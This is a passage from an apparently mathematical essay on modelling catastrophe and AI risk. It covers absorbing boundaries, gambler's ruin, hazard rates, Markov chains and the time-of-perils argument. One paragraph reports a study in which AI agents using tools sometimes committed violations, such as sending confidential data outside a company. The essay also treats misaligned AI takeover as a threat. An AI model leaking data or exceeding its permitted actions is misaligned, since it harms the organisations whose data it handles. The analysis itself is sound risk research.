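| 5 | 99% | 80% | 36% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 37% |

With $L = 2$ and the drift of the running example, catastrophe comes first in 27 percent of worlds and the other 73 percent reach safety. Without the boundary, 14 percent of those that reach safety would later fall to zero. They make up 10 percent of all worlds, so removing the boundary raises the probability of catastrophe from 27 to 37 percent.

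The table also shows that a nearby boundary can reduce the chance of catastrophe more than a better trend does. A world whose safety is not improving but which has a boundary at 1.5 has a lower chance of catastrophe than a steadily improving world with no boundary. So if some achievable technical or political settlement would end the danger, how far away it is could matter more than the drift.

### Drift that depends on the margin

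So far the drift and volatility have been constant. If they change with the margin, the same method works with a different fair game. The function that turns the margin into a fair game is called the *scale function*. The University of Copenhagen's *One-dimensional homogeneous diffusions* gives its slope, which for a margin that starts above zero can be written

$$S'(x) = \exp\left(-\int_0^x \frac{2\mu(y)}{\sigma(y)^2}\,dy\right).$$

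USC's *OneD Diffusions* (2023) puts its purpose simply: it removes the drift. Measured in units of $S$, the process is a driftless walk, and the chance of hitting zero before $L$ is the distance to safety divided by the whole distance:

$$P(\text{catastrophe first}) = \frac{S(L) - S(x)}{S(L) - S(0)}.$$

When the drift is constant, this reduces to the earlier formula. The University of Copenhagen notes prove that, with no upper boundary, the margin is certain to hit a given lower level if and only if $S$ grows without limit as the margin increases.

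Three cases show how much the shape of the drift matters. All have a volatility of 0.2, a starting margin of 1 and a drift of 0.02 at that margin:

| Drift at margin $X$ | Interpretation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $0.02$ | Progress is steady | 37% |
| $0.02X$ | Safety builds on itself, and so does failure | 32% |
| $0.04/(1+X)$ | Effort relaxes as danger recedes | 50% |

An analyst could not tell these cases apart even with a perfect measurement of today's drift. The third is the most dangerous, although its drift near zero is twice that of the first. This matters for Jedlička's objection that societies notice trouble and respond to it. Alarm helps when the margin is low, but if it fades once things improve, the margin spends longer close to zero.

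Halving the drift in the third case, to $0.02/(1+X)$, makes catastrophe certain. The drift is still positive at every margin, but it fades so quickly that the scale function grows without bound. Positive drift gives a chance of permanent survival only if it stays large enough, relative to volatility, as the margin grows.

With a drift of $0.02/X$, the repair effort grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. The University of Copenhagen notes analyse the same process as the distance of a two-dimensional Brownian motion from the origin, and show that it comes arbitrarily close to zero without ever hitting it. The chance of catastrophe is therefore zero if the boundary is at zero, but 100 percent if the boundary is at 0.05. The second answer is more relevant because no real society can repair itself without limit.

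### A gambler's ruin about AI

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) applies the gambler's ruin to a conflict over AI between a *pro-human movement*, which wants to restrict AI to uses that augment people, and an *AI replacement movement*, which opposes such restrictions. Park and Tegmark fear that people will lose their economic usefulness, and with it their bargaining power in politics and society.

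The pro-human movement has $m$ parts, such as artists, lawyers and other professions, and its opponent has $n$. The conflict starts at battlefield $n$ on a line numbered from 0 to $m+n$. Each battle the movement wins moves the conflict down by one, and each battle it loses moves the conflict up by one. The movement wins the conflict at 0 and loses it at $m+n$. Its safety margin is therefore the distance to $m+n$, which starts at $m$.

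Let $p$ be the movement's chance of winning each battle, and let $\rho$ again stand for $(1-p)/p$. The two-boundary formula then gives its overall chance of winning:

$$q = \frac{1 - \rho^m}{1 - \rho^{m+n}}.$$

Park and Tegmark use $q$ for the chance of winning the whole conflict, not the chance of losing a single step. If $p$ is one half, $q$ is $m/(m+n)$.

The battle odds depend on strength. The pro-human movement has a total strength $F$, divided equally among its $m$ parts, and its opponent has $sF$ divided among $n$. In the simplest version the odds of winning a battle are the ratio of the two parts' strengths, $n/(sm)$. Park and Tegmark then add a *randomness parameter* $R$:

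$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (sm/n)^{1/R}}.$$

As $R$ approaches zero the stronger part always wins, and as $R$ grows every battle approaches a coin toss.

Suppose each side has five parts and the opponent has twice the pro-human movement's total strength. At $R = 1$ the movement wins a third of its battles but has only a 3 percent chance of winning the conflict, because it needs five more victories than defeats. At $R = 4$ it wins 46 percent of battles and 30 percent of conflicts. $R$ divides the adjustment coefficient introduced earlier, so raising it has the same effect as raising volatility. More randomness helps the side that is more likely to lose, which matters when choosing between policies.

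#### Unity and its limits

In this model, splitting the pro-human movement into more parts lets it lose more battles before it is beaten, but makes each part weaker. Park and Tegmark's Proposition 1 shows that when the opponent is strong enough (for all sufficiently large $s$), the movement's chance of winning is highest with a single part and falls steadily towards zero as the number of parts grows. They interpret this as a case for complete unity against a serious threat.

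With five opposing parts and $s = 2$, the formula gives these chances for the pro-human movement:

| Pro-human parts | $R = 1$ | $R = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 2 | 46% | 33% |
| 3 | 22% | 33% |
| 4 | 8% | 32% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |

Unity raises the chance from 3 percent to 60 percent at $R = 1$ but slightly lowers it at $R = 4$. At the higher value, battles are close to coin tosses, so concentrating strength gains little, and a united movement loses everything if it loses its first battle.

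This is consistent with the proposition, which holds for any value of $R$ but only when $s is large enough. At $R = 4$, two parts still do slightly better than one when $s = 5$. One part is best again when $s = 10$, but it wins only 10 percent of the time. Even at $R = 1$, an advantage in strength may not be enough to make one part the best choice. Against ten opposing parts with $s = 2$, two parts win 84 percent of the time and one part wins 80 percent. Park and Tegmark assume throughout their later analysis that $s$ is large enough, citing the money behind AI and the steady growth of its capabilities. Those are reasons to think $s$ is above 1, but they don't show that it exceeds the required threshold, which depends on $n$ and $R$, and nobody has measured either.

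The model can also account for territory by making the drift depend on the margin. With a defender's advantage, each side tends to win battles on its own ground, and with an attacker's advantage it tends to lose them. If a defender's advantage doubles the defender's odds in each battle away from the starting point, then with five parts on each side, $s = 2$ and $R = 1$, the weaker side's chance of winning falls from 3 percent to 0.7 percent. If an attacker's advantage halves those odds instead, the chance rises to 12 percent. A defender's advantage keeps pushing the conflict back to the middle, so it lasts longer and the stronger side's edge has more time to take effect, whereas an attacker's advantage lets a few early victories decide the outcome.

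#### Why members might not unite

Park and Tegmark add a game in which members of the movement vote on whether to unite. Uniting costs each member $c$ at once, and victory brings a benefit $b$ in every later period, which the member discounts at a rate $r$. Any member can veto the plan, and will do so if

$$\frac{b}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{e^r - 1}\,\bigl(q(m_1) - q(m_0)\bigr) < 1,$$

where $m_0$ is the present number of parts and $m_1$ is the smaller number proposed.

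In the table's first column, merging five parts into one raises the chance of winning by 57 percentage points. A member should agree to merge if the discounted benefit of victory is more than 1.8 times the cost. A defeatist who believes $s$ is 20 instead of 2 expects a gain of 0.07 percentage points, and would agree only if the benefit exceeded about 1,400 times the cost. Members may also refuse because they care little about the future, underestimate what they stand to lose, expect to benefit from the other side's victory, or think the threat is too weak to bother with.

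The evidence for all this is thin. Park and Tegmark offer historical cases, such as a British force of 36,000 that defeated 150,000 scattered Italian troops in North Africa, and quotations from AI executives that could encourage defeatism or complacency. They call this preliminary corroboration, which is fair because they picked cases that fit the model and did not look for divided movements that won. Because the smaller force won, the North African case illustrates the value of concentrating strength better than it tests any particular formula.

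Some assumptions of the gambler's ruin also look doubtful here. Unless the model includes a territorial advantage, it assumes that a movement that has lost four of its five parts has the same odds in the next battle as before. Victory also may not be absorbing. Park and Tegmark describe the protections against AI that Hollywood writers and actors won in their 2023 contracts as temporary wins, which legislation could make permanent. But laws can also change, so a pro-human victory at state 0 may need defending, as a contract does. If so, the model's upper boundary for safety overstates the chance of lasting success, as a boundary at 2 does in the running example.

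### A civilisation with two ends

The same mathematics can describe much larger setbacks, from which civilisation might recover. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* sets out a *Markov chain*, a list of states with a fixed probability of moving from each to the others. Its two absorbing states are extinction and an interstellar civilisation, which the essay treats as permanently safe. The other states are a struggle for survival after a collapse, preindustrial society, industrial society, a time of perils in which technology can destroy civilisation, and settlement of several planets.

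The essay argues for asking how likely humanity is to reach the safe end eventually, not only whether it would "recover" from a collapse. A civilisation that rebuilds will re-enter the time of perils and could collapse again.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a civilisation in the time of perils has a 60 percent chance of becoming interstellar, a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 30 percent chance of collapse. After a collapse it has a 90 percent chance of rebuilding and facing the same odds again. Looking one step ahead, as in the gambler's ruin, gives the chance $u$ of eventual success:

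$$u = 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.9 \times u,$$

so $u$ is 82 percent.

Sienicki and Sienicki calculate the same risk in a single step, multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that it leads to an existential loss. This formula is correct as long as the second factor includes the risk from every later collapse. A civilisation that has just collapsed has a 74 percent chance of ever reaching the safe end, so the second factor is 26 percent and the risk from collapse is nearly 8 percent. A modeller who used only the 10 percent chance of failing to rebuild would get 3 percent.

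In this *cyclical* version each new civilisation faces the same odds as the last. In the essay's *decay* version the odds worsen, since earlier civilisations may have used up accessible coal, oil and phosphorus. Suppose each collapse halves the chance of going from the time of perils to the stars and adds the lost probability to the chance of extinction. The chance of success today is then 69 percent, and a collapse would cut it to 31 percent. A collapse therefore destroys 55 percent of humanity's prospects, compared with 10 percent in the cyclical version. This supports the essay's guess that, on some plausible assumptions, a collapse could be comparable in expected loss to extinction. The guess depends heavily on the rate of decay, for which the essay gives no estimate. The essay also mentions that later societies might be more cautious with dangerous technology, which would improve the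 odds.

The chain models AI only coarsely. The essay treats a takeover by misaligned AI as equivalent to extinction, but its stated limitations include the lack of detail on AI and the possibility that unusually successful or unsuccessful safety work could change the risk in ways that don't track technological progress. The chain also averages over histories, so two civilisations in the same state after the same number of collapses have the same probabilities of each future outcome, however they got there. Absorbing-boundary models make a similar simplification, because their future probabilities depend only on the current margin.

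The third version, which focuses on the time of perils, comes closest to a moving margin. It divides that period into years of progress, and a setback such as a deep recession can undo several of them. The essay supposes a 0.2 percent annual risk of collapse and a depression that sets civilisation back ten years. The ten extra years of exposure add about 2 percent to the chance of collapsing before reaching other planets. If a collapse would reduce the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression takes away about 0.4 percent of the long-term future.

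## Computing when it happens and how the hazard changes

The running example has a 37 percent chance of ever reaching zero, but that figure doesn't distinguish a catastrophe in ten years from one in the year 3000. When drift and volatility are constant, an exact formula gives the probability of catastrophe by any given year, and the hazard rate follows from it.

### The reflection principle

Suppose first that the drift is zero. We want the chance that a margin starting at $x$ reaches zero within $t$ years. If we let the margin continue past zero and check only its value at year $t$, we miss the paths that fell below zero but were back above it by year $t$.

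The *reflection principle* counts them. When a driftless margin first touches zero, it is equally likely to go up or down from there. Each path that goes on to finish below zero therefore has an equally likely mirror image that finishes the same distance above. Half of the paths that touch zero finish below it, so the chance of touching zero is twice the chance of finishing below:

$$P(T \le t) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-x}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right),$$

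where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $z$. For a margin of 1 and a volatility of 0.2, this gives 11 percent in ten years, 62 percent in a century and 87 percent in a thousand years.

With drift, a path and its mirror image are no longer equally likely. It is easiest to reflect the part of the path before it touches zero, so that the mirror image starts at $-x$. Any path from $-x$ that finishes above zero must cross zero on the way, so these paths correspond exactly to the worlds that hit zero and then recovered. The mirror image rises by $2x$ more than the original over the same period, and upward drift favours large rises. The original is less likely by a factor of $e^{-2\mu x/\sigma^2}$, which is the same for every path. Hence

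$$P(T \le t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-x-\mu t}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right) + e^{-2\mu x/\sigma^2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-x+\mu t}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right).$$

The first term covers worlds whose margin would be below zero in year $t$, and the second covers those that touched zero earlier and would have recovered by then if catastrophe were reversible. After a century, 7 percent of worlds in the running example are in the first group and 25 percent are in the second. Checking the margin only in year 100 would therefore miss about four fifths of the catastrophes.

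As $t$ grows with positive drift, the first term vanishes and the second approaches $e^{-2\mu x/\sigma^2}$, the hitting probability from the gambler's ruin.

### The distribution of dates

The rate at which the formula rises is the probability density of the first-passage time:

$$f(t) = \frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x+\mu t)^2}{2\sigma^2 t}\right).$$

Statisticians call this the *inverse Gaussian distribution*. It describes when a Brownian motion first reaches a fixed level, whereas the Gaussian, or bell curve, describes its position at a fixed time. Louis Bachelier derived the inverse Gaussian in 1900 while studying share prices, and Erwin Schrödinger and Marian Smoluchowski each found it again in 1915.

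If the drift is positive, the densities for all dates add up to less than 1, because some worlds never hit zero. Such a distribution is called *defective*. Medical statisticians use defective distributions in cure models, where some patients never relapse.

In the running example, the total probability of reaching zero is 0.37. Of the worlds that reach zero, half do so by year 26 and 87 percent by year 100. The density is highest in the ninth year, but a few late failures raise the average date to year 50.

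Reversing the drift from +0.02 to −0.02 makes catastrophe certain. It also multiplies the first-passage density by the same factor, $e$, at every date, so the distribution of catastrophe's timing, given that it happens, is the same in both cases. Someone who could study only failed civilisations might learn how fast their margins drifted but not in which direction. With zero drift, catastrophe is also certain, and half of worlds reach it within 55 years, but the average waiting time is infinite.

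### Two models with the same century risk

Now suppose an analyst believes only that the chance of catastrophe this century is 32.1 percent, as in the running example. A constant hazard can match that figure. The required rate is $-\ln(1-0.321)/100$, or 0.387 percent a year. The two models then give:

| Years from now | Absorbing boundary | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 0.39% |
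| 10 | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 97.9% |
| No limit | 36.8% | 100% |

In the first year, the constant-hazard model is about 11,000 times as dangerous as the boundary model. The boundary model becomes more dangerous in about year six, but after a century the constant-hazard model is again more dangerous and remains so. A world that has survived until then has a 93 percent chance of surviving forever in the boundary model, while in the constant-hazard model its expected remaining survival time is 258 years.

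The century estimate determines only the cumulative hazard up to year 100, which is 0.387 in both models, so it can't be used to choose between them. After year 100, the boundary model adds a total of 0.071 over all future time, while the constant-hazard model adds another 0.387 every century.

*Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* starts from the probabilities in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which include a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century. The post models how each risk changes over time, with the AI hazard growing exponentially and the hazard from engineered pandemics staying constant. The resulting total risk is 18 percent over the century, and the expected time until catastrophe is 194 years.

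About half of those 194 years depend on what happens after year 100, when the post holds the AI hazard at its final level of 0.7 percent a year forever. If every hazard ended in year 100, 82 percent of worlds would survive forever and the expected time would be infinite, even with Ord's estimates unchanged. The expected time also depends on when the risk falls within the century. The post describes the AI risk as doubling every five years, but its coefficient and 194-year result both fit doubling every ten years. With a five-year doubling, the same method gives about 150 years.

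### Three shapes of hazard

The hazard rate at time $t$ is the density of catastrophes at that date divided by the share of worlds still surviving, $h(t) = f(t)/S(t)$. Multiplying out the square in $f$ gives

$$f(t) = \frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\; e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2 t)}\; e^{-\mu x/\sigma^2}\; e^{-\mu^2 t/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

At first the factor $e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2 t)}$ dominates. It is about 4 in a million after one year of the running example, so the hazard starts near zero whatever the drift. The hazard then rises as the margins spread out, and its later behavior depends on the sign of the drift.

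If the drift is positive, the share of survivors levels off at 63 percent while the last factor keeps shrinking exponentially. The hazard therefore falls quickly to zero.

If the drift is zero, the last factor is always 1. For large $t$ the density approaches $x/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ times $t^{-3/2}$, and the share of survivors approaches $2x/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ times $t^{-1/2}$. Dividing one by the other gives

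$$h(t) \approx \frac{1}{2t}.$$

Neither the starting margin nor the volatility appears in this result. After 500 years without catastrophe, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year.

If the drift is negative, every world eventually fails, so the share surviving at time $t$ is the integral of the failure-time density $f$ from $t$ onward. The density's decay rate approaches $\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)$ a year, so at late times the surviving share is about $f(t)$ divided by that rate. The hazard is $f(t)$ divided by the surviving share, so it also approaches $\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)$ a year.

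| Year | Drift 0.02 | Drift 0 | Drift −0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.46% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.00004% | 0.05% | 0.63% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |

The hazard falls after its peak even when the drift is towards catastrophe, so a declining risk doesn't show that the underlying trend is favourable. In the last column, the hazard falls only through selection, as the worlds nearest catastrophe tend to drop out first. The survivors' average margin eventually settles at 4, although every world started at 1 with a downward drift. Aalen and Gjessing note that doubling the drift towards the boundary quadruples the long-run hazard.

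They also give a formula that explains the shapes. At any moment, the hazard is $\sigma^2/2$ times the slope, at zero, of the distribution of survivors' margins. Only worlds with margins very close to zero can fail in the next instant, and the slope measures how many there are. The slope is near zero at first, rises as margins spread towards the boundary, and falls again if the survivors move away.

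The starting distance determines how long the hazard rises. With the drift and volatility of the running example, the hazard for a world that starts at 0.2 peaks in the fifth month, at 46 percent a year. For a world that starts at 5, it peaks in about year 140, at 0.003 percent a year. The death rate after a heart attack is very high at first and then drops sharply, and Aalen and Gjessing suggest that this may be because the patients start close to the boundary.

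A larger starting margin therefore helps most in the early years. Doubling it from 1 to 2 cuts the hazard in year 10 by a factor of about 38, but the hazard in year 100 by a factor of only 1.6. By then, the better-protected group still contains fragile worlds that would already have failed with a smaller margin. Aalen and Gjessing found this pattern in 193 patients with throat cancer. Patients whose disease was less advanced at diagnosis had almost no hazard for about a year, and then their hazard gradually caught up with that of the others.

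The model fits other data less well. In a comment published with Aalen and Gjessing's paper, Eberly, Grambsch and Connett applied it to 1,612 people with HIV and found that a standard survival curve fit better, especially in the first four years. They suspected that the model fit poorly because it requires the hazard to start at zero. The same requirement makes a margin that changes continuously a poor model of a sudden AI takeover.

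These results assume that the drift is known. Aalen and Gjessing also let the drift vary between individuals according to a normal distribution, which makes the average hazard eventually fall as $1/t^2$. An analyst who is sure that the drift is zero must expect catastrophe eventually, but one whose best guess is zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 should put the chance of permanent survival at 24 percent, because the drift may be positive.

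### When a constant hazard returns

A positive drift that lasts forever is a strong assumption. Institutions may instead restore safety to some customary level after each setback and let it slip back after each gain. The simplest model of this has a drift that pulls the margin towards a fixed level $m$:

$$dX = \kappa(m - X)\,dt + \sigma\,dW.$$

If $m = 1$, the volatility is 0.2 and $\kappa = 0.08$ (so the pull closes 8 percent of the gap each year), the margin would typically stay within about 0.5 of its usual level without the boundary. Zero is only twice that distance away, and a run of bad luck will eventually bring the margin down to it. Catastrophe is therefore certain, and the hazard settles at 0.78 percent a year.

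The hazard settles for the same reason as in the earlier five-step walk. The survivors reach a stable distribution, called a *quasi-stationary distribution*, whose slope at zero no longer changes.

Aalen and Gjessing show the same thing for a driftless margin under a ceiling that it can touch but not cross. If the ceiling is at a height $L$ above catastrophe, the long-run hazard is

$$\frac{\pi^2\sigma^2}{8L^2}.$$

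With a volatility of 0.2, a ceiling at 2 gives a hazard of 1.2 percent a year, and a ceiling at 5 gives 0.2 percent. Most processes that can move back and forth between all their surviving states should have a constant long-run hazard. How the hazard changes before it reaches that constant is harder to predict. *The shape of the hazard rate for finite continuous-time birth-death processes* (Crossman, Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen, 2011) shows that the shape of the hazard can be inferred from the quasi-stationary distribution only under specific conditions.

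So a constant hazard is a reasonable summary of a world that repairs itself but never improves. The hazard is extremely sensitive to $m$, the level at which the world repairs itself. In the example, raising $m$ from 1 to 2 lowers the hazard about 200-fold, to roughly 1 in 25,000 a year. If $m$ rose steadily, even by 0.01 a year, the hazard would fall fast enough to make permanent survival possible.

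#### Not knowing the margin

A hazard can also come from poor information. Duffie and Lando (2001), in *Term Structures of Credit Spreads with Incomplete Accounting Information*, study a company whose owners know the exact value of its assets and close it when that value falls to a certain level. The company's bondholders know that level but see only occasional, imprecise accounts.

In their example, the company defaults when its assets fall to 78. An exact report valued them at 86.3 a year ago, and this year's report gives the same figure. If the new report is also exact, the chance of default within a year is about 2.9 percent. If it has a typical error of 10 percent, the chance is about 6.7 percent, because the true figure may already be very close to 78.

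The gap is widest over short periods. When investors know the asset level and it is above the boundary, the chance of default in a short period shrinks faster than the period does, so the hazard rate is zero. With imprecise accounts, the hazard rate is positive. Duffie and Lando explain why with a random walk in which assets move up or down by $\sigma\sqrt{h}$ in each short period $h$. Only a company one step above the boundary can default in the next period. The density of possible asset levels is zero at the boundary and rises from there with some slope, so the chance of being one step above is about the slope times $\sigma^2 h$. Half of those companies step down and default. Dividing by $h$ gives a hazard rate of $\sigma^2/2$ times the slope.

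This is the same formula as Aalen and Gjessing's, but the distribution now describes one observer's uncertainty about a single company instead of a population of survivors. Similarly, in the running example, suppose an analyst measured the safety margin as exactly 1 ten years ago and has since learned only that no catastrophe has occurred. The analyst's probability of catastrophe in the coming year is then 1.1 percent. If the analyst takes a new exact measurement and the margin is still 1, the probability drops to about 1 in 3 million, and if the margin is 0.3, it rises to 11 percent.

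An AI forecaster who can't measure the margin is therefore right to use a hazard rate, even if catastrophe is the end of a gradual process. As with Westover's cliff, the end can still be sudden. In Duffie and Lando's model, bond prices can fall abruptly at default even though the company's assets declined smoothly. But poor information doesn't make the hazard constant. Without further measurements, the estimated hazard follows the first column of the hazard table and reaches 0.10 percent a year by year 100.

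### Chains with several states

Models with a handful of states fall between those with a single hazard rate and those with a continuous margin. A *continuous-time Markov chain* works like the chain for civilisation described earlier, except that the world can change state at any moment, at fixed rates. *Hazard-rate representation for Phase-Type distributions* shows that the overall hazard is the average of the catastrophe rates in each state, weighted by the probability of being in that state given survival so far.

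Suppose the world is either calm or in crisis. Crises begin at a rate of 2 percent a year. A world in crisis returns to calm at a rate of 20 percent a year and suffers a catastrophe at a rate of 5 percent a year. The hazard of catastrophe starts at zero and rises if the world is calm today, and starts at 5 percent and falls if it is in crisis. In both cases it approaches 0.38 percent a year, and after about 20 years the starting state hardly affects it. By then, about 7.5 percent of surviving worlds are in crisis. The chance of catastrophe in the first century is 30 percent from a calm start and 43 percent from a crisis.

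*Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* proposes adding "elevated states" similar to this crisis, such as a world where three degrees of warming makes nuclear war more likely. Its worked example has only one surviving state, so it is a hazard model with several causes of catastrophe. The example still shows how those causes compete. Removing nuclear war, which has a 0.1 percent chance over the century, lowers the total risk by only 0.08 percentage points, because some of the worlds spared nuclear war would suffer another catastrophe instead.

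*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) uses Markov chains to model the reliability of systems that contain AI. The states might be normal operation, minor failure, major failure and repair. Replacing a component with AI changes the relevant transition probabilities and may add new kinds of failure. The modeller then simulates how long the system lasts.

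In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) recorded 357 runs of an AI agent that used tools such as files and email to complete office and technical tasks, and fitted a chain to the data. They classified each step as safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated, where a violation might be sending confidential data outside the company. The violated state is absorbing because the agent cannot take back data it has sent. The fitted chain implies that every agent left unsupervised will eventually commit a violation.

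Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this result to a design choice: the record of what data the agent has seen and what tools it has used can only get worse. But the result would hold even if agents could recover. In any chain with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, absorption is certain if there is only one absorbing state and the chain can reach it from every other state. Real runs also end, after 8.3 steps on average, and agents doing system administration or debugging committed violations in only 3 to 4 percent of them. Adding a second absorbing state for "task finished safely" would bring the probability of a violation below 1, as the interstellar state does for the probability of catastrophe in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*.

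The probabilities over a few steps are more informative. In communication tasks, an agent in the mild state had an 85 percent chance of a violation within five steps, while in the two technical categories the chance was below 5 percent from any state. Oddly, when all the tasks were pooled, the mild state was more dangerous than the critical one, at 46 percent against 30. This is partly a selection effect, since mild states were most common in the communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation.

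Predicting the next state from the last three states instead of one also raised accuracy from 75 to 84 percent, and a statistical test rejected the assumption that only the present state matters. A chain for the whole world probably needs more than two states, since five seem to be too few to describe an office assistant.

### Do repeated small risks make ruin certain?

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that society should never accept a risk of global, irreversible ruin, however small. Someone who accepts a one-in-ten-thousand risk because it seems reasonable as a one-off will have the same reason to accept the next one and the one after that, and anyone who keeps taking such risks will "eventually go bust with probability 1."

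If each exposure carries the same risk, the chance of ruin rises towards certainty as exposures accumulate. At a risk of one in ten thousand per exposure, it reaches 50 percent after about 6,900 exposures and 63 percent after 10,000.

The conclusion fails if the risks shrink fast enough. Let $p_n$ be the chance of ruin at the $n$th exposure, given survival until then. The chance of surviving them all is

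$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\cdots = e^{-H},$$

where each exposure adds $-\ln(1-p_n)$ to the cumulative hazard $H$, which is very nearly $p_n$ when the risk is small. Ruin is certain only if $H$ grows without limit. Suppose the first exposure has a risk of one in ten thousand and each later one is 1 percent safer than the last. The risks then add up to 0.01, so even infinitely many exposures bring ruin with a probability of only 1 percent.

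The same condition applies in continuous time. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* gives the example of a population that grows exponentially, so that ever fewer disasters are large enough to kill everyone. Some populations die out early, but many grow so large that they survive indefinitely. A falling hazard is not sufficient, however, because it has to fall quickly. Three hazards that all start at 1 percent a year give these chances of survival:

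| Hazard after $t$ years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.005% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% divided by $1 + t/50$ | 58% | 22% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1% divided by $(1 + t/50)^2$ | 72% | 62% | 61% | 61% |

The second hazard makes catastrophe certain even though it falls towards zero. Catastrophe is also certain for a driftless margin, because its hazard of $1/(2t)$ adds up to infinity, though very slowly. In the running example, catastrophe is not certain. Shocks hit the margin every year forever and each year has some chance of catastrophe, but the cumulative hazard reaches only 0.46.

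A single dangerous transition doesn't make ruin certain either. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* treats it as a spike of hazard that multiplies the survival curve by a fixed factor, so a 10 percent risk leaves 90 percent of worlds on the curve they would otherwise have followed. Total hazard is also finite in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where the danger ends once AI surpasses human experts. In its baseline scenario, 25 percent of worlds survive.

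Taleb and colleagues partly recognise the limits of their theorem when they say that some risks are practically zero, because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. But even a tiny constant risk leads to certain ruin if it lasts forever, so the theorem alone cannot separate the risks they would forbid from the ones they accept. Survival is also weaker evidence than it looks. As they remark, we would not be here if the earth had been less lucky, so we would see an unbroken record of survival whether the risk was small or large.

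Their argument is much stronger against a policy than against a single decision. A regulator who approves every project with a risk below one in ten thousand has no reason to expect the risks to shrink, and the total grows with the number of projects. The total stays finite only if something keeps pushing the risk down. Nagaraj and Lee argue that some safeguards are better suited to this than others. In their model of an arms race between AI-assisted attackers and defenders, removing a dangerous capability from a system altogether protects it against attackers of any future strength. Detection loses its value as attackers improve, so defenders have to keep investing to keep up.

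A regulator could also limit the total directly. A cumulative budget of 0.01 would keep the chance of ruin below 1 percent forever. The regulator could allow 0.005 this century and halve the allowance each century after that. But the tenth century would then have to keep its risk below about 1 in 100,000, and no present-day regulator can guarantee that.

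## Testing the time of perils argument

A risk that never shrinks makes catastrophe certain. It also limits the value of reducing the risk today, because a world that escapes one catastrophe soon faces another. Thorstad uses this point against people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable, far more so than fighting poverty or disease. He calls the first belief *existential risk pessimism* and represents it by a risk of 20 percent a century.

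### The value of one safer century

Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value $v$, every century carries the same risk $r$, and nothing after a catastrophe has any value. The expected value of the future is then

$$V = v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

The future is worth four centuries like the present one if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent.

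Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by $fr$. A world that survives it gets $v$ for the century itself and $v(1-r)/r$ for everything afterwards, which add up to $v/r$. The programme is therefore worth

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

The risk $r$ cancels out. When $r is higher, a proportional cut raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future after survival is shorter by the same factor. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent, and even removing this century's risk altogether is worth only $v$.

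A programme aimed at one danger is worth less. If AI accounts for a part $b$ of the total risk $r$, cutting that part by a fraction $f$ is worth $fv \times b/r$. Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10 percent from AI and one in six overall, so in this model eliminating the AI risk for a century is worth 0.6 centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, makes the same correction to a well-known estimate for pandemics. In one of that estimate's models, a large biosecurity programme costs 18 to 50 dollars per year of life saved. If humanity also faces a total risk of 20 percent in every century, the cost rises to 7,100 to 20,000 dollars, and to five times that if the programme reduces risk only in the present century.

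Thorstad tries several changes to the model, and most of them don't help the pessimist. One measures the cut in percentage points. A cut of 0.1 points is worth 0.005 centuries if the risk is 20 percent and half a century if it is 0.2 percent, so a higher risk now makes the cut less valuable. Another lets the value of a century grow with the square of its number. A 10 percent cut is then worth 4.5 centuries if the risk is 20 percent and almost 50,000 if it is 0.2 percent. Even a programme that permanently lowers a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth only five ninths of a century.

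### What a time of perils changes

The change that does help is to let the risk fall. Suppose it stays at $r$ for $N$ centuries, counting this one, and then drops to a lower level $r_l$ forever. The value of a cut in this century's risk becomes

$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}.$$

The first term covers the perilous centuries and never exceeds $v$. The second is the chance that the cut saves the world this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining perils, times the value of the safe era. For a 10 percent cut in a 20 percent risk, Thorstad gets these values, in centuries:

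| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

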